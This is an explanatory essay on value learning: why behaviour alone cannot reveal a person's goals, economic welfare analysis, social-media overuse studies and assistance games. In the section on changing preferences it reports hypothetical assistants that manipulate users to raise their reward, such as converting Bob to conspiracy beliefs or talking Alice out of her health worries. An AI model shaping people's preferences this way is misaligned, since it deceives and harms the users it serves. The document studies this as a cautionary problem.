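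These reasons are suggestive but not conclusive. The details about chocolate and wine are already part of the policy, which includes what each person would pay after seeing each number, so they show that the correct pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy. A better reason is that the correct pair also determines how far each action falls short of the best one. In the degenerate pairs, this shortfall is the same at every step. Unless a short program can calculate the true shortfalls from the policy, the correct pair must contain information that the policy doesn't. Nobody has found such a program, but one may exist.

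Even if the conjecture is false, favouring simpler explanations would still leave the reversed pair plausible. An observer who was sure that the man cared about when he got up still could not tell whether he wanted to get up early or late.

### Where the missing assumption could come from

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree, although the same theorems apply to their inferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what counts as a goal or a mistake. Observation cannot supply these assumptions. Because language models learn from human writing, they might give an assistant some of these shared judgements.

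Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate one such assumption with a poker game. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could hold except four tens. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but combined with these different beliefs, both lead her to call.

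If Alice were a computer program, an observer could tell the two versions of her apart by reading the code. One would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. But this method assumes that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and nothing in a human brain has a label. In practice, we would watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. If she folded strong hands, we would conclude that she wanted him to win, but only because we had already assumed that she isn't perverse.

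In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier argued that writing down a suitable assumption would itself be very difficult. In his "easy" problem, an assistant has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

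His main point is that an assistant's model of human error determines how much it can improve on a person's own decisions. A perfectly accurate model of the person's behaviour only allows the assistant to imitate them, mistakes included. To do better, it also needs information about which parts of the behaviour to correct. Ordinary machine learning doesn't provide this, because it rewards accurate predictions, and a model can predict a mistake accurately without classifying it as a mistake.

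Christiano also doubts that human error has a simple description. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped, not from a rational agent with some noise added. If the brain as a whole is optimising anything, it is most likely reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their goals. He expects a full account of how people depart from their goals to be about as hard to write as a full account of their behaviour.

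Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow areas where people act almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. An application at Google Maps supports him. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. But Christiano thinks a simple model of error would probably fail for people designing a city or running a company, whose decisions have much wider consequences.

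### Three assumptions put to the test

Shah and colleagues asked whether an assistant could learn how a person plans instead of starting with a detailed model. They considered three assumptions that might make this possible.

One assumption is that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. An observer who sees the man handle many alarms, trains and appointments then has to explain all his behaviour by a single way of planning. This makes it harder to explain each occasion by a different bias. But even if someone always acts perfectly, an observer can still suppose that they always do the worst thing possible and want the opposite of what they seem to want. The assumption may also be too strong, since people could have different biases in different areas of life.

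Another assumption is that people act close to optimally. This excludes the reversed explanation, because someone who always does the worst thing is as far from optimal as possible. The third assumption is that the observer knows the person's goal in some tasks. On the day of a flight, the man presumably wants to be up in time. If he hits snooze then too and misses his plane, the observer learns something about how he plans and can apply it to ordinary mornings.

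The tests used simulated people in randomly generated 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some simulated people planned perfectly. Others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, looked only a few steps ahead, or were too confident or not confident enough that their moves would work. Each of these six types also had a version that made random errors.

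The planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. The researchers could fix the rewards and adjust the network until it reproduced the person's behaviour, or fix the network and infer the rewards by adjusting them instead. They could also adjust both at once.

The observer had 8,000 policies from each type of person. In the version with known goals, it was given the rewards for 7,000 tasks, learned the planner from those tasks, and then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. In the version that assumed near-optimal behaviour, it was given no rewards. The researchers first trained the network to imitate perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

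They scored each method by calculating the best plan for the rewards it inferred and measuring how much true reward that plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows the average over all twelve types of person and the results for three of them.

| What the observer assumed | All twelve types | Perfect planner | Noisily rational | Naive discounter with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
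| No errors | 67% | 87% | 9% | 53% |
| Noisy rationality | 80% | 74% | 91% | 77% |
| Only that the planner is the same across tasks | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| The same planner, and close to optimal | 86% | 89% | 91% | 76% |
| The same planner, and known goals in some tasks | 90% | 87% | 91% | 99% |

Assuming only that the planner stayed the same barely helped. The score was identical for all twelve types of person, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on the behaviour and that the network had fitted all of it with the planner. This is close to the indifferent pair that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Adding either of the other assumptions solved most of the problem.

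The method that learned almost nothing about rewards was also good at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 64% for the method that assumed near-optimal behaviour and 62% for the one that was given some goals. Shah and colleagues also inferred rewards with an exact planning calculation in place of the network. Acting on the rewards inferred this way earned 98% of the maximum for the perfect planner, yet the method predicted only 26% of the actions. Several actions were often equally good, which makes high accuracy difficult for any method, but predictive accuracy was still a poor guide to whether a method had inferred the goal correctly.

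Shah and colleagues were cautious about learning the planner. For the perfect planner, the exact calculation scored 98%, compared with 87% and 89% for the two successful learning methods. They concluded that approximating the planner with a network lost more than learning people's biases gained. This holds for people who made no random errors, but for the noisily rational person the exact calculation scored only 9%. Its average over all twelve types was 72%, well below both learning methods.

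All of these people were simulated, and no assistant will see a real person complete 8,000 similar tasks. The assumption of near-optimal behaviour can also mislead. If the man wants to be up at half past six, his behaviour is far from optimal, because he fails every morning. The assumption therefore makes it seem more likely that he wants to sleep, even if he is really weak-willed. Knowing his goal on the days when he has a flight could correct this mistake, but somebody has to decide that he wanted to catch the plane.

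### The same problem in economics

The economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, prove a similar result that holds even if people never make mistakes. They ask which situations, meaning menus of options, make a person better off. However many choices an observer records, and from whatever menus, the record is consistent with any one of those menus being the best for the person. People choose between the options within a menu, so their choices don't show how they would have felt with a different menu.

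Suppose a woman chooses candy whenever she can have candy or an apple. She may like candy better, and then removing it would make her worse off. Or she may find it unpleasant to resist the candy. If an apple is worth 3 to her when it is the only option, candy chosen over an apple is worth 2, and an apple chosen over candy is worth 1, she still chooses candy when she can have either, but would be better off if candy were not available.

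Asking her to choose between the two menus may not help. She might never remove the candy herself because doing so would make her feel weak, yet be happier if someone else removed it. Similarly, someone who always shares money when she can might enjoy giving, or might give only to avoid guilt and prefer not to have the choice.

Economists who study decisions over time face a problem even closer to that of inverse reinforcement learning. In their *dynamic discrete choice* models, the reward for each action has one part that the observer tries to estimate and a random part that only the person knows, such as how tired he feels today. Given both, the person always chooses the best action. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that with a standard distribution for the random part, this model gives exactly the same probabilities of behaviour as the entropy version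 of noisy rationality. If the man gets up on time one morning in ten, we cannot tell from the data whether he did so at random or had a good reason on those days.

Rawat and Rust explain why economists cannot recover a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together from their choices. With ten states and two actions, a complete policy has only ten numbers, which are the probabilities of choosing one of the actions in each state. The rewards, the discount factor and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to take about 200 numbers to describe. Uncertainty about beliefs also limits predictions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies which actions an AI system might take in new conditions when an observer is unsure how the system represents the world.

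Economists have their own version of the greedy pair, in which an observer sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. If the man hits snooze 90% of the time, snoozing gets ln 0.9, or about −0.1, and getting up gets ln 0.1, or about −2.3. The model then reproduces his behaviour perfectly. It also gives every future state a value of zero, because that value is the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities, which is ln 1. The rewards only restate how often he takes each action, so the observer learns nothing about what he is trying to achieve.

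To get a unique answer, economists usually add assumptions, such as that people's beliefs are correct, that the discount factor is known, and that one action in each state has a known reward. Rawat and Rust warn that the last assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but can make wrong predictions when conditions change. Assuming correct beliefs is also a problem, because it excludes the false beliefs that might explain a person's mistakes.

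Watching people in different conditions can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments reveals their rewards, except for a constant that doesn't affect their choices. The proof assumes that the observer knows the person's planner, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer doesn't know it.

### Using obvious goals to find mistakes

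Economists also use situations where the goal is hardly in doubt, much as Shah and colleagues did in their tests with known rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants to win the game. Because they took the reward as known, the researchers could infer what players believed about their chances when serving in different directions.

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin turn this idea into a general method. An observer first finds choices where the person's preferences are obvious and uses them to infer what the person believes. If those beliefs are wrong, the observer looks for a general pattern of error, then allows for it when interpreting choices where preferences are less obvious.

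In one of their examples, a woman has just seen a fair coin land heads three times. She can choose a bet on the next toss that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, or one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. The first bet is worth $105 on average and the second $102.50, but she takes the second. If she cares only about the average payment, she must think the probability of tails is above about 0.54. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, and when she has seen no tosses she chooses correctly. She seems to believe the gambler's fallacy, that after a run of one result the other is due.

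Now she bets for fruit. After three heads, she can choose between two bets. The first gives her four apples on heads or four oranges on tails, and the second gives her five oranges on heads or five apples on tails. She chooses the first. With a fair coin, the second bet gives her the same chance of each fruit and more of it, so her choice makes no sense if her beliefs are correct. But if she thinks tails is more likely, she has accepted less fruit for what she sees as a better chance of oranges, so she must like oranges more. An observer who understands her mistake can therefore work out what she wants, even though the mistake keeps her from getting it.

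This method also depends on a normative assumption. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that an observer could always describe the woman as perfectly rational by supposing that she enjoys betting on tails after three heads. They reject this explanation because it is odd and because the gambler's fallacy also predicts her behaviour in other situations. That is a good reason, but it is a judgement about what people are like that an observer could not infer from her bets alone.

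The choice is less clear when the possible mistake concerns the person's own future behaviour. Suppose the man never puts his alarm on the far side of the room, where he would have to get up to switch it off. He may naively expect to get up without this precaution, or he may know that he won't but dislike having to restrain himself. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that these two explanations can be impossible to distinguish in simple settings.

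Their method suggests a test in which someone offers the man a small payment each evening for correctly predicting whether he will hit snooze. If he keeps wrongly predicting that he will get up, he probably has a false belief about himself. This test assumes that he wants the money and that the payment is too small to change when he gets up. It would show what he expected to do, but would not prove that getting up was his real goal.

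Another possibility is to ask people what they would count as a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. Participants could reconsider choices that broke the rules. Many wanted to follow the standard rules and revised their choices to fit, so they supplied the normative assumption themselves. But people's answers may not be stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

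## Which goal counts when a person is in conflict with themselves

A woman opens a video app at ten in the evening and tells her assistant that she will stop at 10:30, but at midnight she is still scrolling. Suppose the assistant had a perfect model of what she believes, how far ahead she plans and how strongly each video tempts her, and could predict the minute she would put the phone down. It would still have to decide whether to close the app at 10:30, because part of her wants to stop and part of her wants to go on.

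### Four candidates for her goal

Her *revealed* goal is the one her behaviour serves. If that goal counts, she wants to watch videos until midnight, and the assistant should find her some good ones. But if she also set a timer for ten o'clock, that behaviour suggests she wants to stop earlier.

Her *stated* goal, the one she tells people about, is to stop at half past ten. It is easy to find out, but she may have said it because it sounded sensible, or without much thought.

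Her *reflective* goal is the one she would endorse after considering which of her desires she wants to act on. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. One of his examples is an addict who craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to determine what he does. In the same way, the viewer may want another video and wish that this desire did not control how she spends her evenings. But she might decide, on reflection, that two hours of silly videos are a fine end to a hard day and that her resolution came from guilt. The assistant can't observe this goal directly, and her answer may depend on when she reflects and who asks.

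Finally, her goals differ over time. At six in the evening she wants an early night, at eleven she wants another video, and at seven the next morning she wishes she had slept. Hyperbolic discounting can explain why her preference reverses as the moment approaches, but not which preference should count. The ones she has when calmer aren't necessarily more trustworthy, because at six she doesn't yet have to give up the video, and by seven she has already enjoyed it.

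### Counting only the choices that never conflict

One response is to act only on the choices that a person makes consistently. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that option x is better for someone than option y if she never chooses y when x is available. The rule needs no theory of why she chooses as she does. Under weak assumptions, it also never produces circular rankings, such as x above y, y above z and z above x.

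Suppose the viewer can stop at half past ten, at midnight or at three in the morning. At six she chooses half past ten, but at half past ten she chooses midnight. She never chooses three o'clock when either earlier time is available. The rule therefore ranks both earlier times above three o'clock, so the assistant can safely help her avoid staying up that late. But it doesn't rank half past ten against midnight, which is the comparison the assistant needed.

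An experiment with coffee mugs shows how wide such gaps can be. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) reports that students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. If one person had both valuations, Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank the mug above $3 and below $8, but it would not determine whether she is better off with the mug or with $5.

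Bernheim and Rangel accept this, and advise a planner "to live with whatever ambiguity remains". They also suggest reducing the ambiguity by discarding suspect choices, which people make when something impairs their ability to pay attention, process information or carry out their plans. If scrolling late at night counts as impaired, the only choice left is the one she made at six, which favours half past ten.

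But deciding what counts as impaired takes a normative assumption. In another experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Hunger may have distorted the afternoon choices, or people who had just eaten may have failed to imagine being hungry. The inconsistency shows that the time of day affected the choices, but it doesn't show which choices were mistakes.

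### Is there a rational person inside?

Other economists try to infer what a person would choose with full information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control. Daniel Hausman, the philosopher who argued that choices depend on beliefs, calls this *preference purification*. Kőszegi and Rabin's correction of a gambler's beliefs about coin tosses is one version of it. Infante and colleagues object that the approach treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. Removing the errors in the shell is supposed to reveal what the inner agent wants, but the economists never explain how that agent forms its preferences.

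To test the idea, they imagine a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he can't work out from this how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. If he has no decisive reason to choose either, he makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent. Correcting all of Joe's mistakes would then reveal no hidden preference, because he wouldn't have one.

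The argument doesn't apply to every choice. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake. They also allow that a model with two competing systems may suit drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail. A viewer who resolves every night to stop watching, and fails, resembles those drug users more than she resembles Joe, who never resolved to eat fruit. Her repeated resolutions are good evidence that she wants to watch less, but weaker evidence that there is an exact time at which she would ideally stop.

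*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by separating two notions of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, while structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, we don't have to assume there is a flawless reasoner inside her. But attitudes can fit together in more than one way. The viewer would be free of conflict if she always stopped at half past ten, but she would also be free of it if she watched until midnight without regret.

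### Building a goal out of partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal, proposes that an AI system construct a goal from a person's conflicting preferences. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the proposal as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the right assumptions and the system does most of the inferring.

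The system starts with *partial preferences*, which are comparisons a person makes in her mind between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rested tomorrow rather than tired. Each is weighted by how strongly she feels about it. Desires about desires raise or lower the weights of other preferences. The system then adds up the weighted preferences.

Suppose the viewer's wish for more videos has a weight of 3 and her wish for sleep has a weight of 2. On these weights alone, she should keep watching. But she also wishes she were less attached to her phone. If that wish halves the weight of the videos to 1.5, she should stop, but if it reduces the weight by only a quarter, to 2.25, she should still keep watching.

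This method can give an answer where Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives none, and it doesn't need a consistent inner self. But the answer depends on how the designers measure and combine the weights, and there is no true goal to check it against. Asking about preferences can also create them, so Armstrong wants to rely on brief hypothetical questions that disturb a person's state of mind as little as possible. *Full toy model for preference learning* works through the procedure for a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and notes that there may be a cleaner way to combine them.

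### How more scrolling can mean less value

A guest at a party eats nearly all the crisps in a bowl, and the host refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to introduce a model of online platform users. In the model, each user has an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a reflective self that looks ahead.

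The viewer watches one video after another. While she is still interested, each is worth v to her on average, but takes time that she could have spent on something worth W. After each video she remains interested with probability q. There is also a probability p that the video is so moreish that her impulsive self starts the next one before her reflective self can decide. This gives two formulas:

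value of the session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the time when she is interested. She watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average in this phase and gains v − W from each. The second term covers the time after she has lost interest, when she keeps watching only because the videos keep drawing her in. She watches another p/(1 − p) videos on average, gets nothing from them, and loses W on each. Her reflective self foresees this and stays away from the app if the total is negative.

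With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Videos on offer | q | p | Videos watched | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |

Both changes to the original selection raise her viewing from 10 videos to 14, but one makes the session more valuable to her and the other less. A company that sees only how long she watches can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the videos more moreish, her viewing climbs to 20 and then drops abruptly to nothing, because the app is no longer worth opening. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to an addict going "cold turkey". The company in their model wants only to make her happy, but it goes wrong because it treats viewing time as a measure of happiness.

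Moreish videos aren't always bad for her, since they may also be better videos. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, while q stays at 0.9. The session's value then peaks at 14.7, when p is about 0.68 and she watches 12 videos. Her viewing peaks when p is about 0.95, where she watches nearly 30 videos and gets no value from them. The company should make its videos somewhat moreish, but much less so than the level that maximises viewing.

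Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. The model's results follow from that assumption and don't support it. If the impulsive self's enjoyment also counted, the last few videos would be worth something, and the best session would be longer.

### What people do when they can set limits

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran the experiment in *Digital Addiction* with about 2,000 American adults to find out how much of their social media use people would rather avoid. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily time limits for each app on their phone. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases participants couldn't override it on the spot, so they had to decide before the temptation arose.

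Participants were not paid to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them to the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group with the limit function used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 16%. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the function for three weeks. Their willingness to pay is hard to explain if their scrolling showed everything they wanted, because someone without a self-control problem has no reason to pay for a restriction.

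In a separate random assignment, Allcott and colleagues paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It stayed 19 minutes a day below the control group's for the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes below for the three weeks after that. This suggests that scrolling is partly a habit, so using the apps today makes it harder to stop tomorrow. After adding this effect to an economic model, the researchers estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems.

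That estimate depends on the model, and the participants were volunteers recruited at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. The surveys also helped participants set limits that matched their ideal use, which probably made the limits more effective than the limit-setting function alone would have been.

Even if 31% is right, people would still choose to do more than two thirds of their scrolling. Self-control problems also affect some people much more than others. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also titled *Digital addiction*, report that these problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An assistant that cut everyone's use by a third would cut too much for some people and too little for others.

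The brief also warns against concluding that people would be better off without social media. It estimates that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, whereas other estimates suggest that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion to them. Someone can wish she used an app less and still be much better off with it.

### What people react to and what they ask for

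Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared revealed and stated preferences post by post in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The algorithm predicts what people will react to. Participants saw both sets in a random order and indicated for each post whether they wanted to see others like it.

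Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection slightly more than the most recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's selection was also angrier and more hostile to the other political side. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, so for political posts, time spent was a poor guide to what people asked for.

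Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 posts by these answers and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Many people might, on reflection, want to hear from those they disagree with, in which case a feed built on their stated preferences would fail them too. However, the pool was small and the algorithm had chosen about half of it, so civil posts from the other side may have been too rare for anyone to ask for more of them.

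Behaviour can also mislead when a person isn't in conflict. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about values such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in their feeds. Users' own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted among those posts.

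The posts that people liked and reposted mostly fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted less well, and those that Democrats replied to went slightly against their values. Someone who argues with an infuriating post may be doing exactly what she wants, but she hasn't asked for more posts like it. X's algorithm can nonetheless give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which replies bring more such posts, which draw more replies. They have not tested the loop directly, and replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions they recorded.

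### When the assistant can change what the person wants

A feed that a person reads every day may change her preferences as well as respond to them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later she tells it to disregard that request and order a burger. The assistant has to choose which instruction to follow. It could also soothe her worries about her health until she is content with burgers, which would satisfy the later Alice but would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

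Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function depends on their state of mind, which the assistant's actions can alter. In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates each showing at −100, but one showing turns him into a believer who rates each further showing at +100. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0. If the assistant scores each showing by how Bob feels at the time, three showings are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the assistant converts him.

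Letting Bob's initial preferences decide would prevent this. But if he is already a believer when the assistant arrives, the same rule makes the assistant keep him a believer and draw him back if he loses interest. The rule can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

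Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose preferences should count, and find a cost in each.

| Whose preferences count | Cost |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment, added up over time | The assistant gains by making her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation pays even sooner |
| The person's at the start | She can't change her mind, and may end up unhappy |
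| Those she would have developed without the assistant | It can't help her to develop better ones, and may still push her towards things she comes to hate |
| The person's at each moment, but the assistant must not affect how they develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | It may offer clickbait that she soon regrets, and can't carry out long plans |
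| One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it may still change her |
| All the versions of her that could come about, each of which must find the result at least as good as no action | Often the only acceptable course is to do nothing |

Requiring every version of a person to agree is much like Bernheim and Rangel's rule and has the same weakness. It protects people from being overruled, but Bob's two selves disagree about everything the assistant could do, so the assistant must leave him alone. A tutor or therapist who followed this rule strictly might be unable to help anyone whose outlook needed to change.

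These cases are invented, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. Better inference would not remove the problem, because the assistant in these cases already knows every preference Bob could have and what would produce it. The assistant also cannot tell good influence from bad by the numbers alone, since Bob's figures would fit equally well if it had persuaded him to take up running, which he hated on the first day and loved from then on. Carroll and colleagues point out that people often help friends through such changes in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count, and they hope that AI systems can learn to do the same.

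They also suggest letting people judge how their preferences change, which the model doesn't yet allow. Alice might be glad to lose her taste for burgers by discovering better food, but object to an assistant talking her out of her worries about her health. An assistant that knew this could respect Frankfurt's desires about desires without freezing her preferences as they are. It would still have to decide what to do if Alice later enjoyed burgers and no longer objected to having been talked out of her worries.

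## When the person helps the assistant to understand

Most of the methods described so far assume that people don't know anyone is trying to infer their goals. Someone who knows that a robot is watching, and wants it to help, may act differently. While showing it how she makes coffee, she might open a cupboard to show it where she keeps the spare filters, although she doesn't need one today. A robot that assumes she is just making today's coffee as efficiently as she can would misunderstand this.

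### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe such situations as a game between a person and an assistant. This *assistance game* consists of:

- the states of the world, and the actions available to the person and to the assistant
- T(s′ | s, h, a), the probability that state s leads to state s′ when the person takes action h and the assistant takes action a
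- θ, which stands for the person's goal and which only the person knows
- R(s, h, a; θ), the reward, which is the same for both of them
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and goal, which both know
- the discount factor γ.

At each step, the person and the assistant both see the state and each other's actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each of them, with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Because they share the reward, both gain when the person teaches and the assistant learns, although neither teaching nor learning is part of the definition. The assistant doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for her, not for itself.

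In one example, a woman and a robot make office supplies. She goes first, and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At the start, the robot considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples. The table shows what happens if the robot assumes that she makes what she likes best.

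| She makes | Immediate value | The robot infers | The robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5, and 0.25 on average | 90 staples, worth 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each, worth 50 | 51.00 |

She should therefore make one of each, because she loses 0.02 now but gains 4.1 later. The robot draws a slightly wrong conclusion about θ, but this serves her better than if it had correctly learned only that θ is below 0.5. By the same calculation, she does better making one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that expects her to do this will still respond by making 50 of each, so neither can do better by changing policy alone.

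Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people demonstrating a navigation task to a robot. In one case, a demonstrator who acted as if alone went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who chose her route to teach the robot also visited a second rewarding area. Across 500 random reward functions, robots performed significantly better after demonstrations designed to teach.

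The definition assumes that the person knows θ from the start. Real people may still be learning what they want, or may have only partial preferences, never combined into a single goal. The optimal pair of policies also assumes that the person and robot can coordinate perfectly in advance, and the paper leaves open how they would do this in practice. A robot that wrongly expects perfect teaching will draw conclusions even from what its owner doesn't do. If she never asks it to descale the kettle because she doesn't know it can, it may conclude that she doesn't mind limescale.

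### Literal and pedagogic behaviour

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish two ways of acting in front of a robot. A *literal* person does what best serves her goal, as if she were alone. A *pedagogic* person chooses actions that will reveal her goal to a robot that takes them literally. The robot, in turn, can interpret her actions by assuming either that she is literal or that she is pedagogic.

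In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement, but not whether it may walk on the grass. A woman shows it the way, and the routes along the pavement and across the grass are equally good. If the grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both use the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, then sees her take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, the probability rises to 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67%. If it assumes she is pedagogic, the probability rises to 100%, because she would have crossed the grass if it were allowed.

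Real teachers are less consistent than this. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, let the strength of teaching vary:

P(demonstration | goal) ∝ P(goal | demonstration)^α

The term on the right is the probability that a literal observer would assign to the true goal after seeing the demonstration, and α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative demonstrations. When the grass is allowed, this probability is 1 if she crosses it and 1/3 if she takes the pavement. She crosses the grass 75% of the time with α = 1 and 96% of the time with α = 3.

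Ho and colleagues found that people's demonstrations matched the model's qualitative predictions in two experiments. In one, 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth ten points. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. The experimenters told some participants that another person would watch their demonstration, and that this learner's points would add to their own bonus. These participants were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, which brought them no closer to the goal but showed the learner that the colour was safe.

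### When the assistant misjudges the teacher

A robot may not know whether someone is teaching it or just getting on with a task. Milli and Dragan prove that taking a teacher too literally is safer than looking for lessons where there are none. In any game where the person and the robot share their rewards, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. Pedagogic person, robot that expects teaching
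2. Pedagogic person, literal robot
3. Literal person, literal robot
4. Literal person, robot that expects teaching

The proof compares each pair with the next one in the ranking. A robot that expects teaching is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so the top pair does at least as well as the second. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one because she has adapted her behaviour to that robot. A literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so that pair does at least as well as a literal person with a robot that expects teaching.

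In the grass example, the robot's average log loss, where lower is better, is 0, 0.20, 0.48 and infinity for the four pairs. It is infinite for the last pair because a literal person sometimes takes the pavement when the grass is allowed, and the robot then assigns zero probability to the truth.

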